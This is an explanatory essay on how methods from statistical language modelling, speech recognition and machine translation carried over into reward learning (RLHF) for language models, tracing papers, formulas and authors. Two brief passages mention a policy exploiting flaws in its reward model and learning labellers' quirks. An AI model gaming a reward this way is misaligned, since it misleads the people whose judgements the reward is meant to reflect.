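# How statistical language modelling methods carried over into reward learning for language models

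## Language models, reward models and how a borrowing is shown

Reward learning uses human opinion to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare pieces of text and pick the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices, so that it gives any new text a score meant to predict human judgement. They then adjust the language model until its output scores higher. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

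*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book-length introduction, traces the origins of RLHF to recent papers and to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, but does not include statistical language modelling among them. The engineers who built speech recognisers and translation systems had also generated many candidate texts, scored them with a learned function, tuned their systems against a score and worried about whether the score tracked what people wanted. The resemblance is close enough to ask how much of reward learning came from that older work and how much was reinvented independently.

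### Probability, cross-entropy and perplexity

A statistical language model is a probability distribution over texts. Rosenfeld, in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, gave essentially this definition in 2000, with sentences as the unit. Nobody can estimate such a distribution by counting whole sentences, because most sentences have never occurred before. The chain rule of probability breaks the problem into pieces:

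P(w1, w2, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

The upright bar means "given". The rule is exact, and it turns the job of scoring a text into the job of predicting each word from the words before it. (Current systems predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. The arithmetic is the same.)

The simplest way to get those predictions is an n-gram model, which uses only the last n−1 words: one word for a bigram model, two for a trigram model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, work through a bigram model of 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a 1990s dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants. In that collection "i" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. The middle column here gives their probabilities for the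 sentence "i want english food", and the right-hand column gives the negative natural logarithm of each.

| Prediction | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| "i" at the start | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| "want" after "i" | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| "english" after "want" | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| "food" after "english" | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence after "food" | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.000031 for the whole sentence. For long texts, such products become too small to be useful, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The right-hand column sums to 10.39. Dividing by the five predictions (four words and the end of the sentence) gives an average of 2.08, which is the cross-entropy loss. It is measured in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

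Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 8. A model that gave eight words equal probability at every step would have the same perplexity, which is why people read it as an effective number of choices. Two thirds of the loss in the example comes from the word "english". Users of the system asked for Chinese food much more often than English food, and replacing "english" with "chinese" lowers the perplexity to about 5.6.

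A fair test of a language model uses text it was not trained on. Jurafsky and Martin report models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for a bigram model and 109 for a trigram model. Speech engineers, however, want fewer transcription errors. Rosenfeld observed that lower perplexity usually brought lower error rates, but that the literature contained many counterexamples. As a rule of thumb, he thought a 5% reduction in perplexity had no practical significance and a 10–20% reduction was noteworthy. Reward learning has a similar gap between a score that is easy to compute and the result people want.

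### The noisy channel

Andrei Markov worked out the mathematics of n-grams in 1913 on the vowels and consonants of *Eugene Onegin*, and Claude Shannon applied it to English words in 1948. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used it for speech recognition. The group was the first to use the terms "language model" and "perplexity" for the technology.

A recogniser has a sound signal A and needs the word sequence W that most probably lies behind it. Gao and Lin (2004), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Statistical Language Modeling*, give the standard formula:

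best W = the W that maximises P(W) × P(A | W)

This is Bayes' rule with the probability of the signal left out, since the signal is the same for every candidate. It models the signal as a clean sentence garbled by a noisy channel, so the listener has to guess the original. The channel model, P(A | W), scores how well a candidate fits the signal, and the language model, P(W), scores how plausible the candidate is as language. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish", which sound so alike that the channel model can hardly separate them, so the choice depends mainly on the language model.

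Splitting the problem this way was practical because training a channel model takes recordings with transcripts, which are expensive, while a language model needs only plain text. Researchers at IBM extended the idea from speech to translation. They treated a French sentence as English that had gone through a channel, and translated it by looking for the most likely English original. Others applied the method to spelling correction and to shortening sentences for summaries, where the language model scored the fluency of the shortened version.

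Gao and Lin made two points that bear on reward learning. First, the language model and the channel model could be just two features in a weighted sum of many, the step that leads to log-linear models. Second, a language model can be used purely to rank candidates, in which case only their order matters. A reward model also ranks candidate texts, but it predicts whether people will like a text, whereas a language model estimates the probability that the text occurs, which can be high for a false statement if it is fluent.

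Researchers in translation and summarisation also needed a fast way to score finished output, and two measures became standard. An IBM team introduced BLEU in 2002. For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of word sequences in a machine translation that also occur in human reference translations. It then combines the four shares into one score, which is lowered if the output is shorter than the references. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin (the Lin of Gao and Lin) published in 2004, is a family of scores for summaries. Most of them work in the other direction, computing the share of a human summary's word sequences that also occur in the machine's summary. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with gaps between them.

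### From counts to neural networks

Counting word sequences misses many that occur in new text. Rosenfeld reported that a third of the trigrams in new articles had never appeared in 38 million words of newspaper text from the same source. Engineers compensated by shifting some probability from sequences they had counted to sequences they had not. But an n-gram model treats "Chinese food" and "Thai food" as unrelated strings, so it cannot use the counts for the first to estimate the probability of the second.

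Neural language models address this by turning each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published an influential model of this kind in 2003. By 2010, recurrent networks, which carry information forward from word to word, clearly outperformed n-gram models. The transformer, which nearly all large language models use, followed in 2017. It computes a weight for every pair of tokens in a passage, so a distant token can affect a prediction as directly as a neighbouring one. It also processes all the tokens of a training passage in parallel.

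The training objective hardly changed through all this. A transformer in pretraining, the long initial stage on a very large body of text, minimises the same average as in the table above, and its developers still report the result. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a common measure for comparing different companies' models, and released OpenAI's own record. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from that record that loss on a fixed set of unseen code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The old caution that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary still applies. Companies split text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their figures to a shared unit such as loss per character.

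Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered with Anthropic's curve and added that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Perplexity therefore describes the model before RLHF and does not measure how RLHF changes it.

### RLHF in three steps

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to other officeholders, executive orders and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

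The usual recipe has three steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians.

In supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers continue training the model on those answers with the ordinary next-token loss. Good answers are expensive to write, and often no single answer is correct for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

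The second step makes use of that. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose. One of the examples in Liu and colleagues is a question about who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the longer answer. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, typically a pretrained language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. The standard assumption linking numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

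P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of responses A and B. If the rewards are equal, the annotator has an even chance of picking A, and if A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every reward would not change this probability.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with high scores. Without a constraint, the policy tends to learn responses that score highly because of flaws in the reward model, so the objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the fine-tuned model the policy started from.

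The measure of distance in that penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes x,

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over x of p(x) × ln[p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose a language has three words: red, green and blue. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. The tuned policy gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. With the policy as p and the reference as q, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 2.4 + 2 × 0.1 × ln 0.3, or about 0.46 nats. With the roles reversed it is about 0.51 nats, so unlike an everyday distance, KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. It is zero only when the distributions are the same.

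KL divergence is the extra cross-entropy loss that comes from predicting one distribution's output with another. If the policy produced a long text, its own loss on that text would average 0.64 nats per word and the reference model's would average 1.10. The difference is again 0.46. For real language models nobody can sum over every possible text, so engineers estimate the divergence by sampling texts from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each text and the reference model's.

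### Three verdicts on a match

A method from speech recognition or translation may reappear in reward learning as a *cited borrowing*, where the later work cites the earlier method as its source. The two lines of work may instead have a *common source*, a third field from which both took the method. The match may also be a *separate arrival*, where no document links the two methods.

To show that a method was borrowed, a citation has to be attached to that method. Listing an older paper among twenty related works shows that the authors knew of it, and perhaps nothing more. A statement that the authors adopted a particular loss or procedure from a particular paper establishes the borrowing. Reused code or data is nearly as good evidence, though a team that trains on a dataset from summarisation research may have ignored every method that earlier researchers tried on it.

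Showing that two fields drew on a common source requires evidence from both, ideally a citation in each that leads to the same work. If a reward-learning paper credits a 1952 statistics article for a formula, reward learning's source is clear, but the translation researchers who wrote down the same formula may have found it elsewhere.

Separate arrival is the weakest of the three verdicts because it rests on a lack of evidence in the documents. People may still have read about a method, heard about it at a conference or half remembered it from graduate school. Someone who published in both fields knew both, which makes borrowing more likely but does not show where a given equation came from. If shared authorship is the only evidence, a borrowing is plausible but undocumented.

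A shared equation is weaker evidence of borrowing than it may seem, because people can arrive at the same equation independently. The Bradley-Terry model is named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had documented it in 1928 for rating chess players. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, and they collect more than a dozen further ways to reach the same formula. I. J. Good's 1955 route shows why there are so many. He required odds to multiply along a chain, so that if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is 3-to-1 over C, then A is 6-to-1 over C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds then add up correctly for every trio only if each competitor has its own strength and the log-odds equal the difference in strengths,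 which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988 reached the same formula from a different starting point. Each looked for the least committal probabilities (those with the greatest entropy) under which every competitor's expected wins equal its actual wins. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Joe seems to have been unaware of Henery's paper. If two people in one small specialism could find the formula independently within two years, a translation researcher and a reinforcement learning researcher could do so decades apart. A shared formula is therefore poor evidence of borrowing when it is simple and follows from reasonable assumptions. Shared arbitrary details, such as an odd constant, a mistake or a peculiar name, are better evidence because two groups are unlikely to arrive at the same one by chance.

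Whether a method counts as borrowed can also depend on how far back one looks. Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon independently brought n-grams into speech recognition at about the same time. Jelinek's group drew on Shannon, and Baker drew on once-classified work by Leonard Baum and colleagues. Judged by these immediate sources, there were two separate inventions, but both trace back to Markov. For reward learning, it is sensible to stop at the nearest earlier work that already contains the method in usable form.

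The missing citation is weaker evidence against a borrowing than one might hope. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 71,500 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that covers translation, summarisation and most work on language models. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the preceding five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. When the paper introducing InstructGPT, a landmark RLHF system, appeared in 2022, a translation method from 2003 was nineteen years old, much older than most work that NLP papers cite.

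Researchers disagree about why the references are so recent. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 papers across 15 fields and found the same trend in all the AI subfields, where the average age of cited works fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. They attribute this to how quickly the fields produce new results, and reject the claim that NLP researchers in particular forget older work. The cause makes little difference for tracing a borrowing, because either way an author could use an old idea and cite only a recent paper that contained it, or cite nobody.

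Citation of older work is also uneven. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) found that the mathematics and linguistics works cited in NLP papers are older, averaging 13 years. So a classic from statistics is more likely to be cited than an equally old paper from speech recognition. The citation record is therefore probably biased towards common sources over borrowings within the field, and some methods that appear to have arrived separately may have been borrowed without a citation.

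## The papers and people that joined the two lines of work

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on people's choices between pieces of text. Lambert's book treats their paper as the start of RLHF on language models. By then, reinforcement learning researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons in video games and simulated robotics, and language researchers had trained translation and summarisation systems on real and simulated ratings. Ziegler and colleagues knew of both efforts, but the methods they credit for learning from people come from the games research, from language model pretraining and from work on music and dialogue, not from translation.

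### Learning a reward from video clips

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. An engineer can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, but would struggle to define or demonstrate one. A person also can't score every attempt, because the algorithms need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed both problems by training a reward model on people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour.

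Three processes run at the same time. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks which is better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward network trains on all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry model with the sum of a clip's predicted rewards as its score. The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. They usually trained three reward networks and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most.

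The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. Human answers were usually only slightly less useful than perfectly consistent ones from a program. Seven Atari games were harder. The system made progress on most of them with 5,500 human comparisons, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also trained behaviours that had no reward function. A hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

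The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, though. When they collected them all at the start, the policy moved on to behaviour that those comparisons didn't cover. On Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies never ended.

Christiano and colleagues credit Riad Akrour's group for their basic approach, and a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others for their way of asking for comparisons. Their bibliography includes a 2012 paper on dialogue systems from INTERSPEECH, a speech conference, and a 2016 paper on learning language games, but no translation research. They cite both language papers in a list of ten related works, without attributing a method to either.

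### Training on ratings of translations and summaries

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber asked whether a translation system could learn from its users' ratings. Facebook, for instance, let people rate its machine translations from one to five stars. The system translates a sentence and receives a score for that one translation, but no correct version. The paper's opening sentence already uses the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

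The researchers simulated the human raters. They computed a sentence-level BLEU score for each translation, treated it as an expert's opinion, and distorted it in three ways. They rounded scores into a few bins, as a star rating does. They added random variation, fitted to 7,200 sentences that several people had rated. They also raised scores to a power to imitate harsh or generous raters. For a harsh rater, a power of 4 turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008.

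Without distortion, one pass over about 167,000 German sentences raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points from 38.3, and one pass over about 165,000 Chinese sentences raised it by 1.1 points from 32.8. Rounding to six or more levels did no harm, and even an all-or-nothing score produced a gain of at least one point. Random variation did the most harm, cutting the gains by about 30% at the level found in the human data.

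More than 95% of those sentences had also been in the system's earlier supervised training, so the gains mainly show how well it could use a weak signal to improve its translations of sentences it had already trained on. On unseen text, training on the ratings added 1.8 BLEU points for German and 0.9 for Chinese. Further training on human translations added 1.5 and 1.2, so the older method was still better for Chinese.

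Nguyen and colleagues trained their system directly on the distorted scores instead of learning a reward. A second network, the critic, predicted what score a half-finished translation would eventually get, and the system learned from the difference between that prediction and the actual score. Christiano and colleagues used the same algorithm, advantage actor-critic, for Atari. Both teams cite a 2016 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and others for it, and neither cites the other, so the two lines of work took this algorithm from a common source.

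*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), from the Technical University of Darmstadt, came closer to Christiano's design. It describes a summariser whose user chooses the better of two summaries. Earlier interactive systems had used each choice for a single update and then discarded it, so they needed hundreds of thousands of choices. Gao and colleagues instead fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to the choices, which a reinforcement learning algorithm could then query as often as necessary. Christiano and colleagues had separated the two stages for the same reason, to get more use out of each human choice. The Darmstadt system was much smaller, learning a new ranking for each set of documents and running on a desktop PC with 8 GB of memory.

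Gao and colleagues at Darmstadt cite the 2017 games paper as an example of preference-based reinforcement learning, a field that already existed. Their system is called APRIL, as was Akrour's 2012 paper, one of Christiano's main sources. But anyone might form that acronym from "active preference reinforcement learning", and Gao's team introduces it without mentioning Akrour. Gao's and Christiano's teams both cite Christian Wirth's work on learning from preferences, so the safest conclusion is again that they drew on a common source.

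In the next Darmstadt paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward that could be applied to any news article. They first criticised ROUGE, which other researchers were using as a training reward. They used a published collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles, in which five crowdworkers had rated each summary. Fewer than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were also rated good by the crowdworkers.

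They then trained a network to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a human-written summary for reference. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings (1 would mean the same order), against 0.26 to 0.29 for the versions of ROUGE they tested. They used the network as the reward for a summariser that selects sentences. In a small test, five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3. A rival system with higher ROUGE scores got 1.66, and some of its summaries contained the same sentence twice. In a second small test, on 20 articles, three people rated a summariser that rephrases sentences at 2.20 when it was trained on the learned reward and 1.75 when it was trained on ROUGE.

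Böhm and colleagues do not cite Christiano's games paper, although three of the six authors had cited it a year earlier. They also write out the Bradley-Terry formula without naming Bradley and Terry, whom the same three had credited in 2018. So a missing citation here is not evidence that they had not read the work.

### Four continuations and a choice

Ziegler and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For their experiments on style, they first trained it further on a collection of books. They gave it an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write up to 24 more. Labellers from Scale AI saw four continuations of each excerpt and chose the best. Showing four instead of two made better use of the time a labeller spent reading the excerpt.

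The best continuation was the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The team then tuned GPT-2 with RLHF, using a KL penalty that kept the text coherent and on topic. One excerpt ends as three people approach a police constable who is studying some papers. In one continuation from the untuned model, they ask to speak to the police officer. A continuation from the model tuned for positive text begins, "He turned to them with a smile."

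With 5,000 choices per task, labellers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one for 86% of excerpts in the descriptive task and 88% in the positive one. Using 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference. The team also tuned a model against a sentiment classifier, a network that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model tuned on human choices 77% of the time. This is the more informative comparison, because the classifier was a ready-made automatic score for roughly the right quality and a few thousand human choices still beat it. (Presumably what makes a product review positive is only loosely related to what makes a scene in a novel happy.)

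The same pool of labellers made the choices used for training and judged the final results. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", since a model can succeed by learning the labellers' quirks. The team also tuned a model for summarisation on 60,000 choices, and it mostly learned to copy whole sentences.

### What the 2019 authors knew and what they used

Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work as the source of three of their methods. They follow Christiano and colleagues in asking people to choose among outputs. They build the reward model on top of the language model's last layer, following a 2018 paper on pretraining by Alec Radford and others. They keep the policy near the original model, following two papers by Natasha Jaques and others, one on generating music and one on dialogue.

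Ziegler and colleagues treat the translation research differently, summarising it without tracing any of their own methods to it. In their survey of earlier work, they correctly describe Nguyen and colleagues as training on BLEU with models of human error. They also mention Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, who had trained a translation system on real ratings in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and an interactive summariser by Gao, almost certainly the one that Gao, Meyer and Gurevych developed from APRIL in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019). They knew this work, so it may have influenced them, but the paper contains no evidence that it did.

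OpenAI's team describes the study by Böhm and colleagues in Darmstadt as "concurrent work". Both teams learned a reward from human judgements of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning in the same year. The Darmstadt team started from the faults of ROUGE, while OpenAI's team started from the view that people express complicated values in language, and that reward learning for language was therefore key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe.

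Language researchers also drew on work on games before 2019. Kreutzer and colleagues cite both 2017 papers, by Christiano's team and by Nguyen's, and Gao and colleagues cite Christiano's. Ziegler and colleagues were therefore not the first to bring the two literatures together, but they added a large pretrained language model as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

Parts of GPT-2's design came from translation research. GPT-2 is a transformer, and it uses byte pair encoding, a way of splitting rare words into common pieces. Researchers had introduced the transformer, and adapted byte pair encoding, for machine translation. The OpenAI team inherited both when it chose GPT-2, regardless of its view of the experiments with feedback in translation.

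### The people

Eight people wrote the 2019 paper. Three of them (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) had also co-written the 2017 paper on games. A fourth, Radford, was the first author of the papers on GPT-2 and its predecessor. None of the eight wrote any of the translation or summarisation papers described above. Judging by authorship, the 2019 paper joined reward learning to language model pretraining.

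Christiano gave his own account in a 2023 blog post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using simulated feedback, as Nguyen's team did that year. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype with recurrent language models, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to study these methods. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019. Christiano had hoped to have a language model version ready by mid-2018.

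Someone who read only the published papers would conclude that OpenAI first combined reward learning with language models in 2019, because the papers don't mention the prototype that Christiano and Radford tried and abandoned two years earlier. That reader would also miss Amodei's advice to use real people. However, Christiano wrote his post from memory several years later, and its subject is whether RLHF did good or harm, so the fact that it doesn't mention translation is only weak evidence that translation played no part.

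Amodei was the first author of the 2015 paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from Baidu, so he would have known that speech recognition systems often use a language model to help choose between candidate transcripts. Neither Christiano's post nor the survey of earlier work in the 2019 paper connects speech recognition with RLHF, so any influence through Amodei is plausible but undocumented.

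Ryan Lowe had closer ties to translation, but he appears in the record later. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper that introduced an actor-critic method for generating text and applied it to translation. Nguyen and colleagues tried to adapt the method but could not get reasonable results, because it relied on reference translations and on rewards for each step. In the same year Lowe was the first author of a paper that trained a network to predict people's scores for chatbot replies. The network was very close to a reward model, but its purpose was evaluation. Lowe co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarisation, as did Ziegler, Radford, Amodei and Christiano, but he was not an author of the 2019 paper. Christiano credits him with leading the effort to put the method into production. The main parts of the method were already in place by then, so Lowe is more likely to have shaped its later development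 than its origin.

Dzmitry Bahdanau's career is the most suggestive link, though he was not an author of the 2019 paper. He was first author of an influential 2015 paper on neural translation and of the actor-critic paper he wrote with Lowe and others. He also co-wrote the 2017 music paper by Jaques, from which Ziegler and colleagues took their KL penalty. In 2018 he was first author of a paper they cite as an example of reward learning in a simulated environment. If anyone carried habits from translation into reward learning, it was most likely Bahdanau. But this argument rests on shared authorship, and Ziegler and colleagues cite a method that Jaques tested on music.

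The exchange between universities and companies was uneven, largely because they differed in their access to data. Academic groups generally used ratings collected by others or a small number of their own. Böhm and colleagues reused a published collection. Kreutzer's group in Heidelberg had tried 148,000 star ratings from an online retailer's customers, failed to learn from them, and then recruited about 30 students to judge 800 translations. OpenAI could order thousands of new judgements on exactly the question it wanted to ask. Money probably helps to explain why OpenAI could try so many variations and go on to larger projects, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Atari experiments cost so little.

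### Rival histories and claims to credit

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, start their account in 1662, with advice in *The Port-Royal Logic* to weigh goods and evils by their probability. They continue through Jeremy Bentham's scheme for measuring pleasure, theories of utility in economics, psychologists' studies of reward in animals, and the mathematics of optimal control. They want to expose assumptions that RLHF inherited, such as the belief that any preference can be measured. Their account suits that purpose but is less useful for tracing methods, because they connect fields that share only a concept or a motive as well as fields where one technique developed into another.

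The same three authors remark that writers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, but the early papers do mention it. Christiano and colleagues discuss it in their introduction, and Böhm and colleagues in their survey of related work.

Lambert's book gives a shorter history, from TAMER, a system that learned a reward from people's scores of its actions, through the Atari experiments to Ziegler and colleagues. It omits the translation research, but Lambert says the chapter is not comprehensive and concentrates on the work that led to ChatGPT, so the omission does not mean he examined that research and rejected it.

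Translation researchers describe the history differently. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) write that RLHF "has recently re-emerged", which implies that it existed earlier. They open their survey of related work with the 2018 paper by Kreutzer and colleagues, which Stefan Riezler co-wrote. But they acknowledge that Christiano's team, in the games paper, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to preferences before Kreutzer and colleagues did.

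Nguyen's website dates this work on RLHF to "the pre-LLM days" (before large language models) and cites the 2017 paper. Nguyen has also described that paper as the first to show that noisy ratings of complete outputs could improve a neural text generator. According to Nguyen, studies with real ratings at eBay and OpenAI followed and eventually led to InstructGPT.

Nguyen's paper came before OpenAI's work on language models, and part of its influence is well documented. Kreutzer and colleagues state that they want to find out whether successes with simulated feedback carry over to real people, and they name Nguyen's paper as one of four such successes. For OpenAI, the only evidence is one sentence in the survey by Ziegler and colleagues, who place the paper among those that use automatically computed rewards. The OpenAI researchers therefore knew of the paper, but there is no sign that they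 built on it.

Counting citations would not settle the matter. One online index lists 105 citations for Nguyen and colleagues, and other databases may well give a different number. Any such count also gives the passing mention by Ziegler and colleagues the same weight as the stated aim of Kreutzer and colleagues. Citations can also be wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticises other work for advertising learning from pairwise preferences without evaluating how reliable the preferences were. It cites Christiano's 2017 paper as an example from summarisation, but that paper's experiments are all on games and simulated robots. The criticism is also a little unfair to Ziegler and colleagues, who did report how often their labellers agreed.

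Part of the dispute is about how much RLHF is to blame for advancing AI capabilities. In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that somebody was bound to develop RLHF eventually. The reader pointed out that, before ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

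Böhm and colleagues' paper supports Christiano on the idea itself, since a university group using 2,500 ratings collected by others arrived at it in the same year as OpenAI. The paper is much weaker evidence on the reader's point about how soon another company would have built the whole system at scale.

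## Choosing texts and collecting human judgements

Reward learning needs texts for the language model to respond to and human judgements of the responses. OpenAI's researchers took the texts from corpora that others had built, mostly for unrelated research, but had much more trouble with the judgements.

### Corpora built for other purposes

Ziegler and colleagues drew on four corpora. Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues introduced CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles, in 2015 for research on reading comprehension. BookCorpus, which supplied the excerpts for the style experiments, came from a 2015 paper by Yukun Zhu and others on matching books with films. The Amazon reviews used to train the sentiment classifier came from work by Julian McAuley and others on recommending products from their pictures. Only the TL;DR corpus, which Michael Völske and colleagues collected from Reddit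 in 2017, was built for summarisation. Reddit is a discussion site where people sometimes add a short summary to a long post and mark it "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read".

OpenAI's team cited all four sources, so this is a cited borrowing, though of raw text more than of method. The summarisers tuned purely by RLHF trained on the articles and posts but not on the human summaries that came with them. Labellers' choices took the place of those summaries. The team did pick up one habit from Reddit. It ended every input, news articles included, with "TL;DR:" so that GPT-2 would continue with a summary. (Forums later supplied data for pretraining reward models as well.)

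A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) continued OpenAI's summarisation work in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained only on TL;DR, rather than the more commonly used CNN/Daily Mail, because copying is hard to beat on news. News articles tend to put the main points first, so the opening three sentences, a baseline called lead-3, make a decent summary. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries 5.54. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, which explains much of the gap, but it still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after the team adjusted for length.

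This surprised the researchers, so they examined the 20 of 143 cases in which labellers had scored lead-3 at least three points above the reference summary. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point of the article, and in 10 it added information that the article didn't contain. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline, which the corpus doesn't include. Anyone who reused the corpus to train summarisers had the same problem.

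Stiennon and colleagues filtered TL;DR from about 3 million posts to 287,790. They removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, all comments, follow-ups to earlier posts, posts longer than 512 tokens and posts on topics such as suicide, and kept only forums that a general reader could understand. They used the remaining posts for reinforcement learning, which needs no reference summaries. Supervised training also required good summaries, so they dropped some summaries for profanity and kept only those of 24 to 48 tokens. This left a final corpus of 123,169 posts.

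The team limited the length of the reference summaries because a longer summary can cover more and so look better. With the references in a narrow range, it could compare human and machine summaries of similar length. The discarded summaries were also worse according to the reward model, which scored them more than 0.5 lower on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means people would prefer the higher-scoring summary about 62% of the time.

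About two thirds of the posts in the cleaned corpus were about relationships. Despite this narrow range of topics, the tuned models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

### Twenty years of judging translations

Translation researchers had been collecting human judgements on a large scale since 2006 at WMT, a yearly workshop that became a conference in 2016. Teams translate the same unseen texts, and people judge the results. The organisers have changed the judging method several times.

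| Years | Method | What the annotator does |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Adequacy and fluency | Scores meaning and readability separately |
| 2007–2016 | Sentence ranking | Ranks several translations of one sentence |
| 2017–2023 | Direct assessment and variants (trial in 2016) | Scores one translation from 0 to 100 |
| 2024–2025 | Error span annotation | Marks errors, then gives a score from 0 to 100 |
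| 2026 (planned) | Contrastive evaluation | Judges several translations side by side |

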